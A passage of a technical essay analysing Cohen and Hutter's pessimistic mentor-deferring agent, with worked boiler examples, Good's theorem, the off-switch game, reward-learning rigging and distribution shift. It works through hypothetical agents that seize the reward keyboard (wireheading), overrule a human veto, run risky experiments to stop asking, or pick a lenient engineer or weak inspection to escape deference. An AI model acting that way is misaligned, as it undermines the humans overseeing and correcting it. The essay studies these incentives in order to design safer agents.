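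One response that Vallinder finds promising is to give each prior a weight that changes with the evidence. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the priors concentrated near 90 percent heads would have little weight, and the agent could ignore them. But the designers would then have to choose starting weights and a cut-off, and they adopted a set of priors largely to avoid choosing weights.

It seems more useful to find out why the interval stays wide. If it narrows as soon as the designers limit the imaginary evidence in each prior, the agent was asking because its priors responded too slowly to data, and the designers should fix the set instead of sending the mentor more questions. Such a limit wouldn't help with the changing urns. It also wouldn't help the agent choose between the theories of actual and recorded harm, because each prior keeps its initial odds. More data of the same kind won't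 settle these cases, so the agent has good reason to ask, provided that the mentor knows something that isn't in the data.

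## Does disagreement last about actions the agent never takes?

Disagreement about untried actions can last forever, because evidence tests a model only on the actions the agent or its mentor takes. That is how the boiler agent's model C (a seam will burst) survived alongside model A (the boiler is sound). If the agent only holds the pressure, the odds between them are still 6 to 1 after a billion readings.

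This kind of learning is on-policy, meaning it concerns the consequences of actions the agent takes. Off-policy questions, about actions it doesn't take, can stay open. Leike and Hutter (2015) point this out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* for AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment and maximises its average expected reward. AIXI learns to predict the value of its own actions correctly, but generally not the value of actions it doesn't try.

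Cohen and Hutter use this limitation to prove their main safety theorem.

### A twin for every event

Let E be any event that has not happened yet, such as raising the pressure. Formally, E is a set of histories that each end in an action, so the history up to and including an action determines whether E happens with that action. Let μ be the true world model, and let $\mu_E$ be a model that gives the same probabilities as μ until E happens and then predicts a reward of 0 forever.

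As long as E has not happened, both models have given the same probability to everything in the history. Bayes' rule therefore leaves the ratio of their weights where it started:

$$\frac{w(\mu_E\mid h_{<t})}{w(\mu\mid h_{<t})} = \frac{w(\mu_E)}{w(\mu)} = c_E .$$

If model A is true, model C is in effect its twin for raising the pressure, and $c_E$ is 0.1/0.6, or one sixth. Only experience of raising the pressure can remove C without also removing A.

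The twin affects the agent's choice as follows:

1. If the twin weighs more than 1 − β, the other models together weigh less than β, so the plausible set has to include the twin.
2. With the twin in the set, any plan whose next action completes E has a worst case of 0.
3. If some other plan has a positive worst case, the agent prefers it. If none does, the zero condition holds and the agent defers to the mentor.

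So the agent can cause E for the first time only if the twin's weight has fallen to 1 − β or below. Since the twin always weighs $c_E$ times as much as the true model, the true model's weight must then have fallen to $(1-\beta)/c_E$. The chance that it ever falls to 1/c of its starting value is at most 1/c, as we saw in the discussion of merging. Putting in the numbers gives the theorem:

$$P(\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ for the first time}) \;\ge\; 1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)} .$$

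The mentor may still cause E when the agent defers. The product $c_E\,w(\mu)$ is the twin's prior weight, so the chance of failure is at most $(1 - \beta)/(c_E\,w(\mu))$. For model C, which has a prior weight of 0.1, a β of 0.95 guarantees only a 50 percent chance or better that the agent never raises the pressure first, while a β of 0.999 guarantees at least a 99 percent chance.

The proof requires the agent's class of models to include the twin. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every world model that a program can compute within certain limits on time and memory, so nobody has to write down E or even think of it. A program for the twin runs the program for μ and also checks at each step whether E has happened. It stays within the limits if the check uses little enough time and memory.

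### How close to 1 does β have to be?

Under the prior that halves a model's weight for each extra bit, the twin's weight depends on how many bits it takes to specify the event E. Suppose the true model has a prior weight of 0.1 and ten extra bits are enough to specify "the pressure goes up". The twin then starts at about 0.0001, and a 99 percent guarantee requires a β of 0.999999.

Now suppose the danger is a particular combination of fuel, weather and valve settings that takes 200 bits to specify, about as many as 25 characters of ordinary text. Its twin starts at about 6 × 10⁻⁶². For a 99 percent guarantee, β must be within 6 × 10⁻⁶⁴ of 1. If the designers keep β at 0.999999, the bound is a huge negative number, so it guarantees nothing.

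Designers have to set β according to how complex the danger is, and no value below 1 works for all dangers. The prior weights sum to one, so fewer than a million models can start with more than a millionth each, but there are about 10⁶⁰ possible 200-bit descriptions.

Avoiding a simple event can protect the agent from complicated ones, though. An agent that has never raised the pressure avoids every danger that involves raising it, however long the danger's full description, because the ten-bit twin is enough to keep the agent from raising it. The engineer rules out that twin by raising the pressure on an ordinary day. After that, only twins with longer descriptions can keep the agent from raising it on a bad day.

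Cohen and Hutter, like the imitator's designers, suggest letting the mentor act alone at first to raise the true model's weight. If that weight starts at 0.1, this can improve the bound at most tenfold, since no weight can exceed 1. It doesn't improve $c_E$, because the mentor's steps leave the ratio between the true model and its twin unchanged unless they bring about E.

### Why the agent stops asking anyway

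The query probability tends to zero even though the twin may stay in the plausible set forever. The agent asks the mentor only if following her might earn more than its own cautious plan. The true model and the twin assign the same value to following the mentor if she avoids E, and the same value to the agent's plan if that plan avoids E. Their disagreement about E therefore gives the agent no reason to ask.

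Cohen and Hutter show, as a corollary, that with β close enough to 1, the agent probably never takes an action that the mentor would never take. The mentor won't be the first to take such an action, and the agent probably won't be either. The class of models has to be able to compute which actions those are, and "never" means with probability exactly zero, so the corollary doesn't cover an action the mentor has even a tiny chance of taking by mistake.

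However, the agent doesn't become a copy of the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns 0.5. The agent's long-run share of heads stays above one half, however close β is to 1. An observer comparing a fair coin with a slightly biased one as the source of the agent's choices will therefore, with probability 1, eventually become 99 percent certain that the source isn't a fair coin. This would probably never happen if the mentor made every choice.

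But the observer becoming certain is also an unprecedented event, and a program can easily check for it, so the theorem applies. Together, the two results imply that for β close to 1, the mentor almost always makes the toss that convinces the observer. Presumably the agent, which prefers heads, brings the evidence close to the threshold but stops short, and one of the mentor's occasional tosses pushes it over. The agent can avoid causing anything unprecedented itself and still create a situation in which an ordinary choice by the mentor does.

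### What counts as a precedent

The protection against an event ends the first time the event happens. The twin for that event predicts a reward of exactly 0 from then on, but true rewards are always positive in Cohen and Hutter's setting, so the next reward rules out that twin. If the engineer raises the pressure once and the next reward is 0.9, the twin for "the pressure goes up" loses all its weight.

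Other twins remain, because raising the pressure a second or third time is also unprecedented. Suppose the twin for the nth raise starts with 1/n² of the weight of the first one, because larger numbers take longer to write down. If β is 0.999999 and the true model's weight is still 0.1, the first nine twins each weigh more than 1 − β. The agent leaves those nine raises to the engineer, and after that it may raise the pressure on its own.

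An event can also gain a precedent by chance. Let E be the gauge passing its red line, and suppose a stuck valve causes this without anyone acting. Any action the agent takes next now belongs to E, so every plan has a worst case of 0 and the agent defers for that step. The next reward refutes the twin. If the reward doesn't reflect the harm, for instance because the escaping steam harms only the neighbours, the twin may have been the agent's only reason to avoid the red line, and the first accident removes it.

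The theorem also allows the agent to gamble. Suppose each raise has a true value of 0.9 but carries a 10 percent chance of sending the gauge past the red line. Under the twin for the red line, raising is worth about 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, because zero rewards follow only one time in ten. Holding is worth 0.5, so that twin won't stop the agent from raising the pressure. If the gauge then passes the red line, the agent defers to the engineer. The theorem still holds, but the engineer takes over too late to prevent the event.

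The twin for the act of raising the pressure could have prevented the gamble, but it disappears as soon as somebody has raised the pressure safely. The guarantee is therefore better suited to unprecedented acts than to unprecedented results of familiar acts. Designers could hope that a more elaborate event, such as "an action with at least a 5 percent chance of passing the red line", would provide protection. But its twin has a longer description and is in the class only if a program can check that condition within the limits.

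### Older results on learning that stops short

An agent can leave a question open forever without being pessimistic. In *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (1974), the economist Michael Rothschild studied a seller choosing among a finite number of prices. This is a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the payoff of the one it picked. Rothschild showed that even a seller who follows the best possible policy may never learn the true demand.

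An invented example shows why disagreement can last. A seller earns 0.5 from every customer at a low price. At a high price, the seller earns 1 if the customer buys and nothing otherwise. The seller gives equal odds to two models, which put the probability of a sale at the high price at 0.9 and 0.1. At first, trying the high price costs nothing on average and gives information. But each refusal divides the odds on the 0.9 model by 9, so after two refusals they are 1 to 81. Another try would then cost about 0.39 in expected earnings, while even perfect knowledge of demand would be worth less than 0.05, with a discount factor of 0.9 per customer. The seller goes back to the low price, learns nothing more about the high one, and never has a reason to try it again. If the high price is in fact better, this happens at least 1 percent of the time.

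Game theorists call the resting point of such a process a self-confirming equilibrium, which Fudenberg and Levine define in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (1993). In this equilibrium, every player responds as well as possible to their beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens during play. Beliefs about what would happen if someone played differently may be wrong, but no player ever sees anything that contradicts them.

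Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2015) add players who dislike not knowing which probabilities are right. In *Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty*, they show that the more strongly players dislike this, the more patterns of behaviour can persist. In the long run, players learn the probabilities for the strategies they use, but they remain uncertain about the others, which makes those strategies less appealing.

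In their main example, a player can take a fixed payment slightly above 1, say 1.2, or try to match the choices of opponents in one of two games. The low-stakes game pays 2 for a match and 1 for a miss, and the high-stakes game pays 4 or 0. Half the opponents choose heads, so the games pay 1.5 and 2 on average. A player who maximises average reward ends up in the high-stakes game. One who judges by the worst case takes the fixed payment, because the games could pay as little as 1 and 0. Taking the payment reveals nothing about the opponents, so her worst-case estimates never improve, and she earns 1.2 per round forever instead of an average of 2. A player with a moderate dislike of uncertainty can get stuck in the low-stakes game because she has learned its odds.

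This player could guarantee an average of 2 by tossing a coin to choose heads or tails in the high-stakes game, but the example excludes randomising. Cohen and Hutter's agent also chooses its own plan only from policies that don't randomise. In a later paper, *Learning and Self-confirming Long-Run Biases* (2017), Battigalli, Francetich and colleagues treat such habits as the outcome of active experimentation by a sophisticated decision maker, so a learner may end up with one even after experimenting.

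The closest parallel to the twins is in Leike and Hutter's paper. They start with AIXI and any computable policy π, and add an environment that behaves like AIXI's usual mixture while the agent follows π but gives only rewards of 0 once it deviates. They call a prior that puts most of its weight on this environment dogmatic. For any chosen ε, the environment's share of the weight is 1/(1 + ε), and it stays there as long as the agent follows π. With ε at 0.1, the share is 91 percent, so deviating can't be worth more than 0.091. The agent therefore follows π whenever π's value under the original mixture is above 0.1, however much better the alternatives might be.

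AIXI maximises a weighted average, so the threat of zero rewards controls its actions only if that threat has a great deal of weight. A twin with weight 0.0001 would lower an average value of 0.9 by less than 0.0001. For the pessimistic agent, the same twin can rule out an action on its own if it is in the plausible set. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) rebuilds the dogmatic prior so that every environment has its own twin, with much more weight than the original.

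A dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow any computable policy, including a foolish one. In Cohen and Hutter's design, the mentor's actions refute the twins that forbid them, so which habits last depends on her past actions as well as the prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats a standard remedy for bad priors, having the agent explore, for example by acting on a model drawn at random from its posterior. But exploration settles disagreements about untried actions by taking those actions, and some may be the ones the twins are there to prevent.

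### The cost of avoiding whatever is new

A twin is constructed the same way whether the event is good or bad. Suppose the boiler is sound and a slightly different fuel mixture would halve the bills. The event "the agent uses the new mixture" has a twin that predicts zero reward forever, and if the event's description is as short as that of a dangerous event, the twin has as much weight. The agent therefore avoids the improvement for the same reason it avoids the danger, until the engineer tries the mixture herself.

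Cohen and Hutter's performance theorem limits this loss, since the value of the agent's policy eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. They also expect the agent to do better than a human mentor in practice, arguing informally that people often overlook patterns that are 99 percent likely to be real and that an agent with β at 0.99 would exploit them. But at that β, the safety theorem covers only events whose twins start with more than 1 percent of the prior weight. The ten-bit event above required a β of 0.999999, and an agent that cautious can rely on far fewer patterns. In their survey of earlier work, they note a danger of such caution, which is that Chris Gaskett found in experiments in 2003 that planning for the worst possible outcome did more harm than good.

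### Can general laws settle the question without a trial?

One objection is that people can learn that too much pressure will burst a boiler without bursting one. They learn general laws from what they have tried and apply them to what they haven't. If the agent's models also share information across actions, perhaps the agent could learn what raising the pressure would do while holding it steady.

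Disagreement about an action the agent never takes can still end if the class of models is narrow enough. Suppose the values of holding and raising add up to 1.2 in every model. Once the agent has learned that holding is worth 0.5, raising must be worth 0.7 in every remaining model, so the agent knows the value of raising without having tried it.

In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) work out when this succeeds for a greedy learner, which always takes the action that looks best under its best-fitting model. They define a decoy as a false model that correctly predicts the reward of its own optimal action, when a different action is in fact better. If the class contains no decoy, the learner's total loss compared with the best action grows at most logarithmically with time. If it does contain one, then after one initial sample of each action the learner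 has some chance, possibly very small, of settling on the decoy's optimal action forever.

Model C of the boiler is a decoy for model A because it correctly values holding at 0.5 but wrongly makes holding the best choice. Slivkins and colleagues find that decoys are the normal case. The greedy learner can fail in almost all problems where the reward is a linear or polynomial function of the action, and in almost all where the only restriction is that similar actions must have similar rewards. It does better if circumstances vary enough on their own and the reward depends linearly on them, because it then sees informative cases without looking for them.

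Unlike a greedy learner, the pessimistic agent needs agreement throughout the plausible set, not just one best-fitting model. The difficulty is greater for this agent because Cohen and Hutter built their model class to contain the twins. For every general law the agent might learn, the class also contains a copy of the law with one exception. Whenever the best action is unprecedented and simple enough to check, the class includes a decoy for it.

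Assuming that similar actions have similar values is weaker than assuming a general law. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) uses such assumptions to estimate a range for how well one policy would do, using data from another policy that never took some of the first one's actions. Suppose the agent has run the boiler at up to 5 bar, where the value is 0.6, and the value can't change by more than 0.1 per bar. At 6 bar the value must lie between 0.5 and 0.7, and at 10 bar it could be anything from 0.1 to 1.

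These ranges can rule out disaster close to what the agent has tried, but they never give a pessimistic agent, which judges each pressure by its lowest possible value, a reason to try a new one. The lowest possible value of an untried pressure is the value of some tried pressure minus an allowance for the distance between them, so it is always below the value of the best pressure already tried. The assumption behind the ranges is also least reliable near a bursting point, where a small change in pressure greatly changes the outcome.

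Tests on something other than the boiler don't remove the twin either. Suppose the engineer tests samples of the seam's steel at twice the working pressure in front of the agent, and none fails. This counts heavily against every model in which weak steel makes the seam burst. But the twin predicts the same test results as the true model, and differs from it only about what happens when the pressure in this boiler is raised. If the tests raise the true model's weight from 0.1 to 0.5, they also multiply the twin's weight by five. The average value of raising the pressure goes up while the worst case stays at 0. Designers who find the twin absurd can lower β or leave such models out of the class, but either change may also remove the protection against real dangers that take just as many bits to describe.

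## Would the agent seek the evidence that ends its deference?

Evidence can't settle what an action does until somebody tries it. If the agent loses something each time it asks the mentor a question, it may have a reason to get that evidence itself. Whether it does depends on how it uses its models to choose actions.

### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent that maximises expected utility never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before it chooses. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof. Let $H_i$ be the hypotheses, $E_k$ the possible results of an observation, and $u_{ij}$ the utility of act j if $H_i$ is true. The value of looking first is on the left, and the value of choosing at once is on the right:

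$$\sum_k \max_j \sum_i P(H_i, E_k)\,u_{ij} \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_k \sum_i P(H_i, E_k)\,u_{ij}.$$

The agent picks the best act for each result on the left side, but a single act for all results on the right. The left side can't be smaller, because the agent could still pick the same act after every result. The sides are equal only if one act is best whatever the result.

The boiler agent that averages over models A, B and C expects 0.78 from raising the pressure. Suppose a free inspection would reveal whether the seam is cracked. If it is, the agent holds and gets 0.5 instead of 0. Its expected value with the inspection is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.83, so the inspection is worth 0.05.

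Before Good, according to Torsell, Frank Ramsey proved a similar result in a note he left unpublished, Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931, and Savage proved the theorem in 1954. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends the theorem to evidence that shifts the agent's probabilities without making anything certain.

### The price of a question

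Now suppose the agent asks the engineer at every step. She knows whether the seam is sound and always chooses well, but the delay reduces the agent's reward by 0.01 each time. The agent could learn what she knows from an inspection, which would reduce its reward by 2. Asking for n steps reduces the reward by 0.01n, so an agent that maximises expected reward chooses the inspection if it has more than 200 steps ahead. If the inspection had only an even chance of giving a clear result, the agent would need more than 400 steps ahead to choose it.

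With discounting, an endless series of questions reduces the agent's return by 0.01/(1 − γ), which is 1 when the discount factor γ is 0.99 and 10 when it is 0.999. The agent chooses the inspection only if γ is above 0.995.

The agent has less reason to inspect if its questions would become rarer anyway. An agent learning a threshold from random readings expects to ask about 18 more times between step 100 and step one million. It would lose 0.18 by asking those questions, far less than it would lose by inspecting. So the incentive to seek evidence is strongest for disagreements that ordinary experience would not resolve.

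If no inspection is available, however, the agent can test the seam only by raising the pressure without asking. If the seam is sound, the agent gains 0.01 per step from then on, because it no longer has to ask. If the seam is cracked, it loses the 0.49 per step it would have earned by asking and holding. The test has a positive expected value when the probability of a crack is below 2 percent, however long the horizon. If the agent lost only 0.001 by asking each question, the limit would be 0.2 percent. The more the agent loses by asking, the greater the risk of a burst boiler it will accept to stop asking.

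### Learning by asking

The agent can bring its models into agreement by asking the mentor, by experimenting on the world, or by influencing which evidence arrives or what the mentor says. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent, Mentee, that defers to a mentor in order to learn. Mentee is more likely to defer the more it expects its beliefs about the environment and the mentor to change, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, if the mentor takes over for a while. Its prior has finite entropy, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and its probability of deferring tends to zero. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor.

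But between questions, Mentee maximises expected reward over its whole posterior. Good's theorem applies to those plans, so the rule doesn't stop Mentee from running a risky experiment itself if the average looks favourable.

An agent may also ask because it wants to serve the mentor and doesn't know what she prefers. In the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and co-workers proposed in 2017, a robot can act, do nothing, or propose an action that a human may veto. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) discusses a robot, Rob, that may book an expensive hotel for Alice. If Rob thinks the booking's utility to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, booking outright is worth 10 and proposing it is worth 18, since Alice would veto a booking she disliked. If the range is −10 to 90, booking outright is worth 40 and proposing it is worth 40.5, so asking is only slightly better.

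This assumes that Alice's answer always reflects her preferences. Suppose it is wrong with probability ε. For the more confident Rob, proposing is then worth

$$0.9\times 45\,(1-\varepsilon) - 0.1\times 5\,\varepsilon = 40.5 - 41\,\varepsilon,$$

which is less than 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2 percent. By the same calculation, the less confident Rob would go on deferring up to an error rate of 31 percent. The more Rob learns about Alice's tastes, the less doubt about her answers it takes to stop Rob from deferring.

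Rob's behavior is consistent with Good's theorem, which gives an agent a reason to listen to its mentor but perhaps not to obey her. Deferring differs from learning because Rob has to obey Alice's veto. At an error rate of 2 percent, deferring is worth about 39.7, while hearing her answer and then choosing freely is worth 40, because Rob would book the hotel whatever she said.

One could reply that Rob is right to overrule an answer that is probably a mistake, and Neth agrees if Rob's prior is reasonable. But the game was supposed to spare designers from having to specify human preferences correctly, and specifying a correct prior over them is presumably just as hard.

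### Learning by experiment

Designers can also build an agent whose only goal is to learn. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes such knowledge-seeking agents as exploring out of a desire for surprise. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) compares the two main kinds. One kind, the entropy-seeking agent, looks for observations it can't predict, so random noise distracts it. If a crack has probability 0.1, the result of a test that shows whether the crack exists has an entropy of 0.47 bits. A coin toss has 1 bit, so this agent prefers the coin toss to the test.

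An information-seeking agent maximises the expected change in its posterior. It learns nothing from flipping a coin that is fair under all its models, so it prefers to test the seam. If that requires raising the pressure, the agent has a reason to do so, unless a burst would deprive it of more knowledge later. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out that knowledge-seeking agents don't have to balance exploration against reward. This helps them learn, but it also means that losing the boiler doesn't count against the experiment.

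An agent that pursues reward can face similar pressure if its designers require it to become as good as possible. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) calls an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if it acts optimally in the limit in every environment of some class. Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove that this requirement is dangerous when the class contains every computable environment.

Their proof uses the opposite of the twins that keep the pessimistic agent from doing anything new. For any computable plan and any recognisable situation that keeps recurring, there is a computable environment that matches the true one until the agent has carried out the plan from that situation one more time, and then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent can rule this environment out only by trying the plan there again. If it stopped trying and were in that environment, it would be permanently suboptimal,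 so an asymptotically optimal agent must carry out every such plan infinitely often. The proof assumes that the true environment doesn't offer nearly maximal reward forever.

If each attempt at a plan has a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying the agent, the agent has a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000 attempts and a 0.005 percent chance of surviving 10,000. Cohen, Catt and Hutter conclude that, with probability 1, any event either happens or becomes inaccessible. They call an agent "incapacitated" if it can no longer bring about its own destruction. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, and it bothered him that he might be missing a great deal.

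An ordinary Bayesian agent explores less than this, because it weighs what it might learn against the reward it gives up by experimenting. In an example from the same paper, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 before some unknown date and 1 after it, and the agent assigns probability 0.5 to the date never coming. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action once at the start is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability it assigns to the action ever giving a reward drops to 1 in 103. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent gives up, perhaps wrongly.

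### Why the pessimist doesn't pay for tests

The pessimistic agent is even less willing to inspect the seam. Suppose it can do so without penalty, then raise the pressure if the seam is sound and hold if it is cracked. This plan is worth 0.9 under model A, 0.8 under B and 0.5 under C. Its worst case is 0.5, the same as for holding without inspecting. Inspection is therefore worth nothing to the pessimistic agent, compared with 0.05 to the averaging agent, and the pessimistic agent will refuse it if it carries any penalty.

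The pessimistic agent gives up value for evidence only if the evidence improves its worst case. Suppose one of two valves is jammed, and the agent's two plausible models differ about which. Opening the jammed valve is worth 0, opening the other is worth 0.9, and leaving both alone is worth 0.5. An inspection would let the agent open the working valve under either model, which raises its worst case from 0.5 to 0.9, so it would give up as much as 0.4 in value to inspect.

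An experiment that has never happened before can't help in this way. Cohen and Hutter show in a corollary to their safety theorem that an unprecedented event is probably never useful to a sufficiently pessimistic agent, because that event's twin predicts only zero reward afterwards. Their agent also evaluates each plan as if it would carry the plan out without deferring again. It doesn't account for the drawbacks of future questions, so it gains nothing by making them unnecessary.

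The imitator doesn't choose actions for their consequences. It runs an experiment on its own only if every plausible model gives the demonstrator some chance of running it.

### Testing whether the keyboard pays

The difference between averaging and worst-case planning matters most for wireheading, in which an agent takes control of the channel that delivers its reward. Cohen and Hutter's example was the agent in Oxford that had both a satisfaction model and a keyboard model of its reward.

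Suppose honest work earns 0.7 per step under both models, and the keyboard model has a weight of 0.05. If that model is right, seizing the keyboard earns 1 per step from then on. If it is wrong, the agent earns nothing for ten steps, returns the keyboard, and goes back to honest work. With n steps to go, the attempt has an expected gain of 0.05 × 0.3 × n and an expected loss of 0.95 × 7, or 6.65. An ordinary Bayesian agent makes the attempt if it has more than about 443 steps left, even though it is 95 percent sure the attempt will fail.

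The agent loses little by trying only because it expects to be able to undo the attempt. If the operators would never be satisfied with the agent again, the attempt would be worthwhile only if the keyboard model had more than 70 percent of the weight.

The pessimistic agent doesn't try even the reversible version as long as its plausible set includes the satisfaction model, because under that model the attempt earns less than honest work. But honest work leaves the ratio of the two models' weights unchanged from the prior. If the prior favoured the keyboard model by 20 to 1, an agent with β at 0.9 would drop the satisfaction model and take the keyboard for good. Cohen and Hutter advise taking their informal argument for the danger more seriously than their informal argument for the remedy.

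### Steering the answers

An agent might also influence what the mentor's answers teach it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward function while pursuing it. The paper calls a learning process riggable if the agent's choice of policy can change the reward function it expects to learn. In an uninfluenceable process, facts about the environment fix the probability of each reward function, and the agent's actions can only reveal those facts.

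Their running example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the first answer as final. In a small grid world, reaching the money pays 10 if the answer is "banker", reaching the stethoscope pays 1 if it is "doctor", and each move costs 0.1. The mother's answer counts as the correct one. The agent's behaviour depends on what it expects to hear:

| What the agent expects | What it does | What it earns by the correct reward |
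|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Walks to the mother for the answer it already knows, then takes the money | 9.5, against 9.9 for going straight to the money |
| Both say doctor | Asks neither and takes the money | −0.1, against 0.9 for fetching the stethoscope |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 on average, against 5.0 for asking the mother |

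When both parents would say "doctor", the agent avoids asking because the answer would lower its reward. Until it asks, it counts the money at half its value and gives itself a reward of 4.9. When every answer is equally likely, the process isn't riggable, because the average of what the agent learns is the same whichever parent it asks. But the agent can still choose to ask a parent whose answer is irrelevant.

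Suppose the building has two engineers, and one of them is lenient. If either engineer's permission determines what the agent should value, the agent has a reason to ask the lenient one. If the agent instead treats their answers as evidence about the seam, it gains nothing by choosing her for her leniency, because a "yes" from someone who nearly always says yes is weak evidence.

Bayesian updating generally protects against planned persuasion of this kind. Model C's expected weight after any test equals its current weight, so no choice of test can lower the agent's belief in the crack on average. A cut-off weakens this protection. With C at 0.1 and β at 0.95, an accurate inspection passes the seam 90 percent of the time. An inspection that misses 46 percent of cracks, but never fails a sound seam, passes it 94.6 percent of the time. That pass lowers C's weight to 0.049, which drops it from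 the plausible set. With this inspection, the agent would raise the pressure on a cracked seam in nearly 5 percent of all cases.

An agent that maximised expected reward would choose the accurate inspection if both inspections reduced its reward equally. But if designers penalised an agent only for asking questions, it would prefer the inaccurate inspection, which ends the questions more often.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest a counterfactual remedy, in which designers tell the agent to maximise the reward they would have written in an envelope if they had never switched it on. The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but it would learn nothing from that about what they would have written. The remedy has a drawback for anyone who wants a mentor to correct the agent as it goes along, because Armstrong and colleagues say that a process people can modify while it runs will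 almost certainly be riggable.

### Reasons not to look

Good's theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility with a single prior, is certain to update by Bayes' rule, and can gather evidence without changing its options or values. Agents that don't meet these assumptions can have good reason, by their own standards, to refuse free evidence. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow argue that the theorem may be false even as advice about free, reliable information, and that an agent should instead make its act depend on the answer to a question.

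For agents with imprecise credences, Neth cites work by Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (2008) and by Bradley and Steele (2016). The fair coin and the coin of unknown bias show how the problem can arise. Suppose the agent can take 0.4 for certain or make a bet that pays 1 if the fair coin landed heads, and it judges each option by its worst prior. The bet is worth 0.5 at first, so the agent prefers it. Whether the agent then learns that the coins match or that they differ, its worst prior gives heads a probability of 0.1, so it takes the 0.4. An agent that foresees this would pay up to 0.1 to avoid learning whether the coins match.

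A rule that makes an agent ask when it is unsure can likewise give it a reason to avoid becoming unsure. The news about the coins, for example, would require an agent with a 40 percent threshold to ask before betting. If questions cost something and the mentor knows no more about the coins than the agent does, the agent is better off not hearing the news.

Cohen and Hutter's agent avoids this problem. It compares complete plans by their worst case over the world models it currently finds plausible. Because a plan can ignore what the agent observes, a free observation never lowers the value of the agent's best plan. The agent doesn't foresee that it will choose again later, with a different set of plausible models.

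An agent that doubts its own updating has another reason not to look. Suppose the averaging boiler agent suspects that it might reverse the result of the free inspection, and so hold the pressure in a sound boiler and raise it in a cracked one. It would then average 0.45, compared with 0.83 if it used the result correctly and 0.78 if it didn't look. If it puts the chance of a reversal above about 13 percent, it should refuse the inspection. Neth argues that any such doubt, however small, makes refusal rational in some situations, and that the doubt is reasonable because exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable. He adds, following Lara Buchak, that agents who give extra weight to bad outcomes may avoid evidence because it could mislead them.

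The incentive to end deference therefore comes from averaging over models while counting future questions against a plan. Requiring asymptotic optimality forces the agent to experiment, whatever the risk. Designers can remove most of the incentive by having the agent judge whole plans on their worst case, or by having it imitate instead of plan. If a worst-case agent also anticipates its own later choices, the incentive can reverse, and the agent may avoid evidence that would oblige it to ask. Removing the incentive leaves the experiments to the mentor, so the pessimistic agent may keep holding the pressure in a sound boiler until she decides to run one.

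## Do unfamiliar situations bring the disagreement back?

The boiler agent's models can disagree forever about raising the pressure because nobody raises it. But the agent can meet situations it didn't choose, such as the first hard frost, fuel from a new supplier or a replacement gauge. A change from the situations an agent learned from is called a distribution shift. Such a shift might make the surviving models disagree again, so that the agent asks.

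If the agent's class of models contains the truth, merging limits how often unfamiliar situations can bring the disagreement back. In practice, designers compare neural networks instead of world models. There is no such guarantee for these networks, and they sometimes all give the same wrong answer to an unfamiliar input.

### How far apart can a surprise push two models?

Two models that have merged in total variation nearly agree on the probability of every future event, including a frost and what the boiler will do in one. So a frost that is likely under both models can't make their predictions differ much.

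To see how much, let P and Q be two models whose total variation distance is now d, and let E be an event that has probability p under P. For any later event A,

$$P(A\mid E)-Q(A\mid E)=\frac{P(A\cap E)-Q(A\cap E)}{p}+Q(A\mid E)\,\frac{Q(E)-P(E)}{p}.$$

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives the left. Each numerator is the difference between the probabilities that the two models give to a single event, so neither can be larger than d, and Q(A | E) is at most 1. After E, the models' predictions therefore differ by at most

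$$\frac{2d}{p}.$$

Suppose d is 0.001. If a hard frost has an even chance of happening this winter, the models can differ by at most 0.004 after one. After an event with a probability of 1 percent, they can differ by 0.2. After a one-in-a-thousand event the bound is 2, which is no restriction at all, since two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. (Grouping the terms more carefully removes the factor of 2, but the last figure is then 1, which still restricts nothing.)

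Rare events can bring the disagreement back. In the earlier example, the two priors never differed by more than one in a million, yet they could disagree completely after a one-in-a-million event.

The same identity limits the chance that a large gap ever returns. Suppose P is true, and consider every history that ends at the first moment when the two models differ by c or more. No two of these histories can both happen. If we multiply the identity by p and sum over these histories, each of the two terms on the right is at most d. The chance of ever reaching a gap of c is therefore at most 2d/c. With d at 0.001, the chance that the models ever differ by 0.1 again is at most 2 percent, and the chance that they ever disagree completely is at most 0.2 percent.

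A surprise can also bring back a model that had dropped out of the plausible set. Suppose a model with 0.1 percent of the posterior assigns a probability close to 1 to the fuel pump failing this week, while the others assign it one in a thousand. If the pump fails, the first model's share rises to about half. This is rare too if the true model is among the others, because a false model's odds against the true one have at most a one in a thousand chance of ever growing a thousandfold.

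### Where the bound gives no protection

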